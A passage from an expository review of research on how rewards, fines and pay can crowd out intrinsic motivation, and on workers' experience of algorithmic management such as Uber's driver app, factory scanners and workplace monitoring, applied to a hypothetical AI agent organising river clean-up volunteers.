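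These children lost interest in drawing because they had expected a reward while they drew. Nobody had broken a promise to them, and the certificate did no harm when it came as a surprise.

Later experiments found the same pattern in other activities. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello studied toddlers of about 20 months, who usually pick up something an adult has dropped. Those who got a toy for helping later helped less often than those who got thanks or no response. Kou Murayama and colleagues had adults in Japan play a stopwatch game inside a brain scanner. Those who had played for money chose to play less in their free time than those who got a surprise payment, and reward-related regions of their brains responded less in a later unpaid session.

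### Why two meta-analyses disagreed

Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined about a hundred such experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards rarely do harm, but Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 studies in 1999 and concluded that they often do. The table compares their results, using numbers from the 1999 analysis, in standard deviations. An effect of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person spent less free time on the activity than about 66% of the unrewarded group.

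| Reward | Free time spent on the activity afterwards | Interest people reported | Cameron and Pierce's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 | Helps |
| Surprise payment or prize | No clear effect | No clear effect | No harm |
| Promised for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 | Slightly less free time, no loss of liking |
| Promised for finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 | No harm |
| Promised for doing well | −0.28 | No clear effect | No harm |

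The two teams agree about praise, surprise rewards and payment for taking part, but disagree about rewards for finishing a task or doing it well. This matters in practice because *The Debate about Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1996) advises teachers to use those disputed rewards to avoid the one harmful effect.

Part of the disagreement arises because Cameron and Pierce averaged dull and interesting tasks together. A reward can't undermine an interest nobody had, and in one study they cite, a reward increased motivation for a less interesting task. Suppose half the experiments use interesting tasks and find an effect of −0.4, while the other half use dull tasks and find +0.2. The average of −0.1 would look harmless despite the harm on interesting tasks. Deci, Koestner and Ryan looked separately at tasks people liked. When Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce did the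 same in 2001, they also found harm on interesting tasks from promised rewards that were only loosely tied to performance.

The teams also sorted the experiments differently. Cameron and Pierce complain that another meta-analysis, by Shu-Hua Tang and Vernon Hall, counted seven studies as rewarding good performance when six of them rewarded people just for doing the task. Moving a few studies between categories can create or remove an effect. The 1999 analysis accused Cameron's group of recording wrong numbers and putting studies in the wrong categories.

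Ryan and colleagues say that nobody has seriously challenged the 1999 analysis, but Cameron published a commentary and a further meta-analysis. Deci, Ryan and Koestner replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001) that the new analysis appeared to contain the same types of errors as the earlier ones.

Lepper and colleagues also thought it meaningless to ask whether rewards do harm in general, because the effect depends so much on the reward. Cameron and Pierce replied that people were already answering the question in textbooks and journals. One psychology textbook contained the line "A reward a day makes work out of play." Cameron and Pierce were right to object, since no one had shown that rewards in general have this effect.

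Eisenberger and Cameron, in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, went further and argued that the harm occurs only under highly restricted conditions that are easy to avoid. But those conditions amount to promising someone money or a prize for doing something they already like, which is not unusual. A charity does this when it starts paying its volunteers. Deci, Koestner and Ryan have the better case about interesting tasks.

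It is less clear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a comparison of research in psychology and economics, notes that nearly all the studies in the large meta-analyses used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, often with young children. Clearing a riverbank differs from these tasks. If Dana goes because she cares about the river rather than because she enjoys picking up litter, the experiments provide little evidence about whether pay would weaken that motive.

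The timing of a reward may also matter. Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach found that people were more interested in an activity when a bonus came immediately than when it came later. This finding seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, and *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* treats it as the main recent support for the view that rewards can strengthen interest. An immediate bonus may lead to more interest because people associate it with the activity itself, whereas a later one feels like a separate reason for doing it.

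### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied the question outside the laboratory, at ten day-care centres in Israel where a teacher had to stay whenever parents came late. They counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for parents who were more than ten minutes late.

Lateness nearly doubled at the six centres that fined late parents, while it hardly changed at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents kept coming late.

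Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known explanation is that the fine worked like a price. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting could now see the extra time as something they were buying. Once they saw it that way, removing the fine only made the extra time free. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, calls this explanation intuitively powerful.

Gneezy and Rustichini also considered a simpler explanation. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would ask them to leave. Parents could infer from the $3 fine that nothing worse was coming. If this is right, they may never have felt very guilty about being late, and they came late more often because they were less afraid.

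The result doesn't hold for every fine. When a French city began to fine parents who collected their children late, lateness fell. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and explained that it was needed because lateness caused trouble for the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most, but all of them made it harder for parents to think they could simply pay for extra time.

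The river agent's streak is somewhat like the Israeli fine. Someone who misses a Saturday loses their streak, and may then feel that the loss makes up for the absence. Dana, who might have sent an apology before the leaderboard existed, may no longer feel the need to.

### Paying too little

In another paper from 2000, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students a 50-question test. Everyone received 60 shekels for coming. Some students earned nothing more, while others earned a tenth of a shekel, one shekel or three shekels per correct answer.

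| Pay per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

In Gneezy and Rustichini's earlier experiment, people offered the smallest payment did worse than those offered nothing, while those offered larger payments did better. The researchers then studied 180 high-school students who collected for charity door to door in pairs. Pairs who only heard a talk about the importance of the cause collected about 239 shekels on average. Those who were also promised 1% of what they raised collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219. The researchers paid the commissions, so no money came out of the donations.

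The student collectors are more like the river volunteers than the puzzle-solvers are, and even the larger payment worked no better for them than no payment. They might have accepted a much bigger commission as a proper wage, but the researchers didn't test one.

Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope found the opposite in *What Motivates Effort?* (2018). In 18 versions of a very boring task, nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. Each pair of presses scored a point. Everyone received a flat fee, and some versions also offered a bonus.

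| Bonus | Average points |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

In a key-pressing task, a bonus worth a cent or two made online workers work about 24% harder. This is strong evidence against the idea that tiny payments usually backfire, since the study was far larger than Gneezy and Rustichini's. But people don't press keys for the enjoyment of it. Online workers also expect to earn small sums, so they are less likely than students collecting for charity to find a cent insulting. The result is therefore more relevant to paid microtasks than to volunteering.

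### Control and the cost of distrust

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of control in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Students played a game for money in pairs. One student, the worker, had 120 points and could give some of them to the other, the boss, who received two points for each point the worker gave. Before the worker decided, the boss could either require a minimum of 10 points or leave the worker free to give nothing.

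Workers gave an average of 23.0 points when the boss left them free to choose, and 17.5 when the boss set a minimum. The boss received double what the worker gave, so a boss who trusted the worker received about 46 points on average, and one who set a minimum received 35. The gap was even wider when the minimum was only 5. A minimum of 20 guaranteed the boss enough to make up for what workers held back. Many workers said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

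This effect turned out to be smaller than it first seemed. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 students and reported the results in 2012. They again found that some workers gave less when the boss controlled them, but the loss was usually too small to make control a bad choice.

The reason for the control matters too. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011) found, as they had predicted, that workers minded a minimum less if it wasn't aimed at them in particular, or if it protected something that already belonged to the boss. So an agent that asks everyone to sign in at the riverbank would probably lose less goodwill than one that asks only Joel to send photographs.

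Being watched can also reduce people's interest in an activity. In a 1975 experiment, Lepper and Greene found that nursery-school children who knew an adult was watching them do an activity were later less keen to return to it. Deci could avoid this problem by observing his students in secret, but an employer who secretly watches staff creates a worse problem.

In these games the boss was another student with something to lose. People may not take it personally when software sets a minimum for everyone, or they may resent it more because they can't argue with it. These games don't show which reaction is more likely. They also lasted only a few minutes, while workers who are monitored for months have to worry about their pay and their jobs.

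### What an offer reveals

In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain many of these results by what people learn from an offer. An employer often knows more than a worker about how unpleasant a job is, or how likely the worker is to succeed. When the employer offers extra pay, the worker may reasonably wonder why it is needed. A child whose parents promise her ice cream for eating a vegetable will suspect that the vegetable tastes bad.

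Suppose a new volunteer values a morning at the river at 5, and the effort of going takes away 4. She goes because she still gains 1. The agent then offers her money. She concludes that the work must be worse than she thought, or that nobody else wants to do it, and now values the morning itself at only 1.

| Situation | Value of the morning | Pay | Cost | Result | Does she go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
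| Before any offer | 5 | 0 | 4 | +1 | Yes |
| Low pay | 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | No |
| High pay | 1 | 6 | 4 | +3 | Yes |
| After the pay ends | 1 | 0 | 4 | −3 | No |

Any wage below 3 makes her stay at home, but she goes if the wage is above 3. Once the pay ends, she stays at home, though she would have gone if nobody had ever offered her money. One change in her beliefs is enough to cause crowding out both while pay is offered and after it ends.

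In Bénabou and Tirole's full model, an employer who understands all this would never offer 2, because the offer would drive the volunteer away. Higher pay therefore gets more effort while it lasts, and the damage appears when it stops. An employer would offer 2 only by mistake, without knowing how people will interpret it. An agent that experiments with different wages could easily make this mistake, and each volunteer who receives the low offer may be left with a lasting false belief about the river.

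The model also suggests that newcomers are most at risk, because they have more to infer from an offer of pay. Dana has already been to the river twice and knows how muddy it gets, so she can learn little about the work from the offer, though she might still infer that the trust doesn't expect her to come without it. The inference can also be favourable, since someone might take a good wage as a sign that the trust values the work. If the agent explains that it is paying because a grant requires it, people may infer nothing from the offer.

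Bénabou and Tirole consider a different mechanism in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). People do good partly to appear generous to others or to themselves. Pay weakens this motive because nobody can tell whether a paid volunteer came to help or to earn money.

Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this idea in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009) by having people press keys to earn donations for charity. Also paying the participants themselves made them work harder when they were alone, but not when they knew they would have to tell others their results. So a wage might do more harm if the leaderboard shows who is receiving it.

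### Blood donors

The sociologist Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood would discourage people from giving it and attract donors whose blood was less safe. Blood donation is a good test of crowding out because most donors are unpaid, donating takes some effort, and blood services keep careful records.

Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked students in Sweden whether they would take a health examination to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed when offered nothing, but only 30% agreed when offered about $7. When they could give the money to charity, 53% agreed. Men showed no clear effect. These results, published in 2008, are the best experimental support for Titmuss, but the study had 262 participants and measured whether they agreed to an examination, not whether they gave blood.

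In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim analysed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, some of which offered gifts such as T-shirts and coupons, and also ran an experiment. Gifts attracted more donors, and more valuable gifts attracted even more. The proportion of people who were ineligible to give blood didn't rise, so the study didn't support Titmuss's worry about safety.

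A substantial share of the extra donors, however, came from neighbouring drives that offered no gift. A blood service that looked only at the drives with gifts would overestimate how much new blood the gifts brought in. The river trust could make the same mistake if its paid Saturdays drew volunteers away from the next town's clean-up.

In another field experiment, *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the three researchers offered past donors gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. The cards increased donations, and larger amounts again had a larger effect. Some people gave blood earlier than they otherwise would have, and others went to a different site. The cards had no long-term effect in either direction, so donors didn't become less willing to give after the offer ended.

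This is much better evidence about volunteering than a puzzle experiment, because it concerns a real sacrifice for strangers. Some people may still have felt insulted and stayed away, since the figures record only a net increase in donors. A gift card from the Red Cross may also seem more like a thank-you than a wage. The donors gave blood at most a few times a year, so the reward never became the routine reason for a weekly activity.

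### Who applies when the rewards are better

Pay can also change who does the work without changing anyone's motives. If the agent advertises the clean-up at $20 an hour, people who care only about the money will reply, and they may take the places of people who care about the river.

Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020). When Zambia recruited community health workers for a new post, the posters emphasised a career in the health service in some districts and serving the community in others. All the recruits then received the same pay and had the same career prospects, so any later difference had to come from who applied and whom the panels chose.

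The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but this was true only of the less able ones. The extra applicants at the top were more talented than the others and just as public-spirited, and they were the ones the selection panels hired. They made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition was 25% lower in the areas they served.

This result depended on the selection panel's choice of recruits. An agent that takes the first fifteen people to reply has no such panel, so it would get the average applicant, who was less public-spirited. A weekly litter pick may not need much talent, but it does need people who will keep turning up.

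*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports a less encouraging result from a charity's recruitment of village health promoters in Uganda. Some potential applicants heard a higher estimate of what they could earn. More of them applied, but they thought the job did less for the community, and strongly public-spirited people were less likely to apply. These people would have stayed in the job longest and performed best. This is close to what Bénabou and Tirole would predict, because the job was new and people had to guess what it was like from the pay.

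The two studies don't contradict each other, because they changed different things. A career can appeal to people who want to do more good as well as those who want a better salary, while a higher estimate of earnings appeals mainly to people who want money. Recruiters may be able to avoid the problem seen in Uganda by saying plainly what the work achieves as well as what it pays.

### When crowding out happens and how long it lasts

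The evidence for crowding out is strongest when people already do something willingly and someone with some authority promises them a reward for it. A small or puzzling payment is riskier than a generous one. Crowding out is much less likely when the work is dull, people expect to be paid, or the reward comes as a surprise.

In laboratory experiments, promised rewards reduce how much people later choose to do the task in their free time by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Publication bias may have exaggerated this modest effect, since small experiments with surprising results are easier to publish than those that find nothing. While the money is on offer, its direct effect is usually bigger than any crowding out of people's own motives, as it was with the blood donors and the online workers.

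Paying people can raise attendance while reducing the number who would come unpaid. In an invented example, fifteen people come to the river clean-up unpaid. The agent offers a wage, three of them leave in disgust, and ten newcomers come for the money. Attendance rises to twenty-two, and the agent records a success. If the wage ends and all the newcomers leave, twelve people remain. If five of those twelve have come to think of the clean-up as a job and leave too, only seven remain. An agent that counted only attendance would not notice the problem until the budget ran out.

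Researchers know least about how long the effect lasts. Lepper and colleagues saw it a week or two after handing out the certificates, and Gneezy and Rustichini followed the day-care centres for only four weeks after the fine ended. Lacetera and colleagues found no lasting effect on blood donors. Pay can even help form a good habit. When Gary Charness and Gneezy paid students to go to the gym eight times in a month, those who had rarely gone before kept going more often for weeks after the payments stopped. The payments probably didn't weaken these students' own motivation because they had little to begin with.

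So the risk of spoiling Joel's motives is not a strong reason for the trust to refuse him a wage. It should be more careful with volunteers like Dana. It could keep some Saturdays unpaid, explain why it pays on the others, and thank people in ways they don't expect. A token payment of $2 an hour would be the worst choice, because it would be too little to help Joel but would still make Dana wonder what the trust thinks of her.

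The streak and the ranking are harder to judge, since most of these experiments used money, certificates and toys. A streak resembles the promised certificate more than the surprise one, because Dana knows about it before she decides to come. But the agent can keep counting indefinitely at no cost, so the trust might never find out whether Dana would come without the streak.

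## What workers managed by algorithms experience

Ride-hailing drivers have worked with targets, streaks and ratings for more than ten years, and many warehouse workers carry scanners that time them. These are examples of *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. The software is usually simpler than an AI agent, but people have worked under it for much longer than any experiment with puzzles or felt-tip pens lasted, so their experience is a good guide to how Joel might feel after a year of getting his shifts and ratings from the river agent.

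### How software directs, evaluates and disciplines people

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research from several fields. It starts from an older theory that employers control work by directing, evaluating and disciplining workers, and finds that employers use software in two ways for each of these purposes. Most of the examples in the table come from this review.

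| Purpose | Mechanism | What the employer uses software to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricting | Limit what workers can see or do | Upwork, a site for freelancers, warned them when they typed "Skype" or "email" in a chat with a client |
| Directing | Recommending | Suggest the choice the employer prefers | Uber urged drivers to go home after three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe |
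| Evaluating | Recording | Track behaviour in detail | A warehouse's scanners logged when workers were late or searched the wrong bin |
| Evaluating | Rating | Score workers, often from customers' opinions | Care.com displayed carers more prominently if they had high ratings and answered messages quickly |
| Disciplining | Replacing | Remove workers quickly or automatically | Upwork closed the accounts of freelancers who kept bidding for projects and never won one |
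| Disciplining | Rewarding | Give rewards immediately, often in the form of a game | Lyft gave drivers challenges, stars and badges |

Foremen did most of these things long before software existed. But Kellogg and colleagues argue that software collects more kinds of data, gives immediate feedback, lets customers judge workers and is harder for workers to understand. It can also save employers money. The delivery company UPS calculated that saving each driver one minute a day could save the company almost $15 million.

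The difficulty of understanding the software matters most for motivation. One telecommunications company expected its salespeople to follow a machine-learning system's recommendations, but the system didn't show what they were based on. The salespeople, whose pay depended on commission, often disagreed with the recommendations about which customers to approach. They complied only superficially, and the company eventually fired many of them. Self-determination theorists would expect such superficial compliance, because people find it hard to adopt a reason as their own when nobody has told them what it is.

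Workers also differ in whether they can appeal to a person. *Algorithmic Management*, an overview of the research, describes three levels. At the lowest, human managers step in when the system prompts them to. At the next, the system runs without needing them, and at the highest, they can't intervene.

### How common it is

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 tools, including software that sets schedules, tracks workers' location, monitors the tone of their emails or keeps a performance leaderboard. The table shows how many managers said their firm used such tools.

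| Country | Any of the tools | Tools that instruct | Tools that monitor | Tools that evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures are high partly because the definition is broad and counts any firm that uses ordinary scheduling software, with or without AI. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reports a much lower figure for software that makes decisions affecting people's working lives. But even allowing for the broad definition, American firms seem to use these tools heavily, since the OECD found that 76% of US managers worked for firms with at least ten of the 15 tools.

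According to the OECD, 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who used them had at least one concern. The most common, cited by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. And 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic, which suggests that workers often can't get an explanation from their manager either.

Most research on the experience of workers managed by algorithms concentrates on warehouses and on gig platforms, which match people with short paid jobs. We know far less about office workers whose employers have added leaderboards.

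### A driver's shift

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) reports a nine-month study of how Uber managed its drivers. Rosenblat and Stark collected about 1,350 items from online forums where drivers compared notes and screenshots, and interviewed seven drivers. If Joel had been driving for Uber in Savannah, Georgia, in 2015, a shift would have gone roughly like this.

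1. Joel logs on and sees a map with some areas in red, where high demand has raised fares. He drives toward one of them. The map recommends a place to work, and the higher fare is a reward.
2. A ride request arrives. He has about 15 seconds to accept it, and the app restricts what he knows by hiding the destination and the fare. He can decline, but Uber expects drivers to accept a high share of requests, such as 80% or 90%.
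3. During the ride, the app records his route. He offers the passenger a bottle of water, because the passenger will rate him from one to five stars. If his average over his last 500 rated trips falls below about 4.6, Uber may replace him by closing his account.
4. He tries to log off. A message says demand is very high and asks if he is sure he wants to stop.
5. The passenger has paid the minimum fare of $5. Uber takes a $1 fee and then 20% of the remaining $4, which leaves Joel $3.20. If he manages three such trips in an hour, he makes $9.60 before paying for fuel and repairs.

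Joel can log off whenever he likes, and no supervisor gives him orders. But Rosenblat and Stark argue that Uber still had considerable control over drivers because it knew so much more than they did. A driver might enter an area where fares were 3.5 times the normal rate and get a request at 1.5 times, because the passenger's location set the price. If many drivers headed for the same area, the higher fares could be gone by the time they arrived.

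Uber also described its demand forecasts in much the same words as its measurements. One driver complained that Uber had promised the biggest night of the year when "everything is dead". Customer support replied that predictions based on earlier years would never be completely accurate, which was true but would have been more useful to the driver before he went out.

Uber had a case for hiding the destination, because drivers who could see it might have refused to go to poorer neighbourhoods. That doesn't explain why Uber also hid the fare. On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, the log-off message is more suspicious. Drivers could see that Uber wanted them to stay, but they couldn't check whether demand was really high.

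People who post on driver forums may have more complaints than other drivers, so we can't use the study to estimate how many drivers felt misled. It is better evidence about how the app worked, since its basic design was the same for every driver.

Uber has since begun to show many American drivers the fare and destination before they accept a trip, but drivers may still not know how the company arrived at the fare. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers. After Uber introduced more variable pricing, the drivers' pay fell and became harder to predict, Uber's share rose, and drivers spent more time waiting for work.

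### The games drivers play

Many drivers nevertheless say they like the work. Lindsey Cameron, a management researcher, told Knowledge at Wharton that she had expected to find exploited drivers, but many of them "really liked it". For *"Making Out" While Driving*, she interviewed 63 drivers, many more than once, in 23 North American cities and drove for 160 hours herself. She found that drivers kept themselves going with games, much as machine operators did in the factory Burawoy studied.

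Drivers playing what Cameron calls the *relational game* tried to give passengers a good time. One driver kept chargers, an umbrella and two blankets in the car, and was delighted when two hungry football fans accepted some summer sausage. These drivers followed their ratings closely. One spent two months trying to get from 4.8 to 4.9 just for fun, although the higher rating brought no concrete benefit. They tended to trust the app's suggestions and believed it was working in their favour.

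Drivers who play the *efficiency game* try to earn the most money in the least time. They avoid conversation and refuse to stop at drive-throughs. One reason they gave was that the car would smell of fries. They don't trust the app to pay them correctly, so they keep their own spreadsheets, and some deliberately drive away from areas with raised fares. They work hard too, but they tend to see the company as an opponent.

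The same app therefore seems to support one driver's motivation and frustrate another's. Part of the reason may be that it measures what the first driver cares about. He can see from compliments and ratings whether passengers enjoyed the ride, which in self-determination theory is information about his competence. But the app doesn't account for fuel, waiting time and wear on the car, so the second driver can't easily see whether he is doing well.

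We can't tell from interviews whether the relational game makes people happy or whether sociable people are more likely to play it. Unhappy drivers may also have left before anyone could interview them. Rosenblat and Stark cite Uber figures showing that only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active a little over a year later.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling* gives Cameron's explanation of why drivers can feel free while software directs so much of their work. In a typical shift, a driver may complete a dozen rides but interact with the app more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions involve what she calls small but "very real" choices, such as whether to accept a ride or move to a busier area.

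In a later paper, Cameron distinguishes drivers who generally follow the app's nudges from those who try to game it, for example by declining several rides in a row to push up fares. Both groups see themselves as skilful and put in effort that benefits the company. She calls this a "good bad job" because the enjoyable choices can hide problems with the work, such as drivers having no say in the rate.

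This makes it hard to judge algorithmic management by asking workers how autonomous they feel. The drivers are right that they have choices, but those choices are about the next ride. When they complain, it tends to be about pay and rules that they can't change.

### Counting what garment workers make

Ride-hailing apps use so many features at once that it is hard to tell what effect any one of them has. *A Numbers Game* (Ranganathan and Benson, 2020) examines an employer that changed almost nothing except how it measured people's work.

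A factory in India made men's suits on 12 production lines. In late 2012, managers installed scanners on three of them as a trial. Workers scanned a tag on each garment before starting on it, and a small screen showed how many pieces they had done and their efficiency as a percentage of a target. The targets hadn't changed. Everyone still earned a fixed daily wage, and the supervisors, who would have had to go to a computer on another floor to see the figures, didn't use them to discipline anyone.

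The scanners still raised productivity on simple work and lowered it on complex work. Ranganathan and Benson compared six years of daily production records from lines with and without the scanners, and one of them spent a year observing and interviewing people at the factory.

Workers with simple tasks turned their numbers into a private game. "Today if I do 80 percent, then tomorrow I try for 81 percent," one said. Another compared watching his figures to following live cricket scores. Nobody had told them to compete, and they didn't discuss their numbers with each other. Ranganathan and Benson call this *auto-gamification*, and think it needs a clear personal goal, a way to compete with oneself and private feedback during the work.

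Workers with complex tasks didn't find the numbers fun. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time* explains that they saw the count as a poor measure of work that required more craftsmanship. A jacket goes through 96 operations and a pair of trousers through 51. A count of pieces is little help in judging how well someone has shaped a sleeve.

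This is unusually good evidence about measurement itself, because the workers were in the same factory with the same kind of pay, and managers assigned them to lines according to the factory's needs. But the study covers only three lines in one factory, and some workers may have suspected that the figures would matter one day, though they told the researchers otherwise.

Higher output also doesn't show that the game was good for the workers. Many aimed for 100% efficiency, although the factory expected only 80% and the average was about 60%. They described getting "hooked". A worker might welcome a game that makes the day go faster, but less so if she learned that she had been chasing a number her managers never expected her to reach.

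This suggests that replacing the river trust's leaderboard with a private count of bags might make an hour of litter-picking more enjoyable. But the count could discourage Ruth if she spends her mornings pulling a shopping trolley out of the mud or showing newcomers what to do, because it would make her look idle.

### Being monitored

The garment workers knew that the scanners wouldn't affect their pay or jobs, but most monitored workers don't have that assurance. In *How Algorithmic Management Influences Worker Motivation* (2022), Marylène Gagné and colleagues apply self-determination theory and argue that algorithmic management, as employers commonly use it, tends to frustrate the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. For example, constant tracking feels controlling, and workers who deal mainly with software have less contact with managers and coworkers. The researchers also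 think employers could avoid much of this harm by designing the systems differently. Software that gives people useful feedback could support their sense of competence, as the garment factory's count did for some workers.

The evidence on monitoring broadly supports this, though the average effects are small. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any gain in performance. The version they published in 2023 covered more than 23,000 people in 94 samples. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small positive correlation with stress (0.11).

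An average of zero could hide the fact that some monitoring helps and some hurts, as it would if we averaged the trouser and jacket lines. But an employer who expects monitoring alone to raise performance will probably be disappointed.

The extra pay people want before they accept monitoring is another measure of its burden. In *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy*, Chen Liang and colleagues ran online experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They varied how much information the employer collected, whether it disclosed its policy and whether workers could remove sensitive information.

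On average, workers on Mechanical Turk wanted another $1.80 an hour to accept monitoring, about 37.5% of their usual earnings, and those on Prolific wanted $1.60, about 28.6%. The percentages are large partly because the pay was so low. The Mechanical Turk figures imply an average wage of about $4.80 an hour, so the average worker there would want about $6.60 for the same job with monitoring.

Disclosing the policy made people more willing to accept light monitoring but not intensive monitoring. Letting workers remove sensitive information didn't significantly reduce their worries about intensive monitoring either. Openness can only reassure workers if what they learn is acceptable, and learning that their employer takes a screenshot every few minutes confirms their fears. These results therefore don't necessarily conflict with Ravid and colleagues' finding about openness.

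Some workers have reasons to want monitoring. Women in these experiments were more willing than men to accept it, partly because they thought a record of their work would protect their pay. Monitoring might also help workers who have no ratings yet. Liang, Hong and Gu (2025), in *Monitoring and the Cold Start Problem in Digital Platforms*, point out that employers mostly choose workers with an established reputation, which makes it hard for new workers to find jobs. A record of newcomers' hours could give employers another reason to trust them.

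On platforms where AI agents hire people, workers often have to document their own work. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found that 37% of 779 task listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, asked for a photograph as proof.

VoxChina's *Money or Monitoring* summarises 2025 research by Jing Cai, Sai Luo and Shing-Yi Wang, who compared monitoring with higher pay at employers in China. They conclude that monitoring can improve the quality of work but reduces retention, and suggest combining it with supportive feedback or rewards for performance.

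### Is software worse than a human boss?

None of this shows that workers would prefer a human to watch them. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek tested that in four experiments with nearly 1,200 people in total, reported in *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (2024).

In the first of four studies, people recalled times when a person or a piece of software had monitored them. In the next two, they came up with ideas while a human or an AI system supposedly monitored and evaluated them. In the last, they imagined working in a call centre. People generally felt less autonomous when monitored by software than by a person, and criticised it more. Those who believed software was evaluating their ideas also performed worse.

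People who imagined working in a call centre felt less loss of autonomy and were less inclined to resist when the employer said the monitoring software was there to help them improve, not to judge them. This fits well with the distinction between informational and controlling feedback. But imagining a job for a few minutes is very different from doing it, and workers in a real call centre would soon find out whether the employer meant what it said.

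A field experiment in a Chinese warehouse suggests the opposite. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bing Bai and colleagues studied Alibaba workers who collected products for customers' orders. For 15 days, half got their lists from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and half got theirs from a person. The researchers assigned the lists by the same rule in both groups.

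The workers rated the machine as fairer by about one standard deviation and collected products 16% to 18% faster. A second experiment with other workers at the company gave similar results.

The results of the two sets of experiments probably differ because the software had different jobs. A person who hands out work may have favourites, and a machine seems less likely to. But someone whose ideas are being evaluated may want a judge who can understand them. If this is right, Joel might be happy for the agent to assign shifts but still want a person to judge how well he worked them.

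### The value of flexible hours

Software also lets some workers choose when they work, which few human managers allow. A company that can match drivers with passengers in seconds doesn't need to know days in advance who will be working. In a survey that Uber commissioned in 2015, 85% of drivers said flexibility was a major reason for driving.

In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), M. Keith Chen and colleagues estimated what this freedom was worth. They used Uber's hourly records to infer the lowest pay each driver would accept at different times. What a driver earned above that amount is their *surplus*, or how much better off the work made them.

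Suppose Joel can earn $18 an hour driving, whether or not he chooses his days. On Tuesday he would be willing to drive for $10, so an hour's work gives him a surplus of $8. On Wednesday his daughter is ill and he wouldn't leave home for less than $30. If he can choose, he drives only on Tuesday and gains $8. If he has to commit to an hour on both days, Wednesday costs him $12 (18 − 30), and he ends up $4 worse off than if he hadn't worked at all.

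Chen and colleagues found that drivers got more than twice the surplus they would have had under less flexible arrangements. Chen had worked for Uber, which supplied the data and had an interest in the result. The estimate also depends on a model of how drivers would behave under schedules they didn't have. But only a very large error would eliminate the benefit, and the finding fits with what drivers say.

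Workers differ in how much they value flexibility. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants for call-centre jobs a choice between positions with different pay and schedules. Most were not willing to give up much pay to set their own hours. But the average applicant would have accepted 20% less pay to avoid a job in which the employer could change their schedule at short notice. People who say they value flexibility may partly mean that they want a schedule their employer can't change at short notice.

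Drivers who need the money can also have less freedom. Rosenblat and Stark describe Uber's offers of guaranteed hourly earnings, which typically required drivers to accept 90% of requests, complete at least one trip an hour and stay online for 50 minutes of every hour. Drivers could still ignore the offer and choose their own hours, but without the guarantee.

### Separating the software from the job

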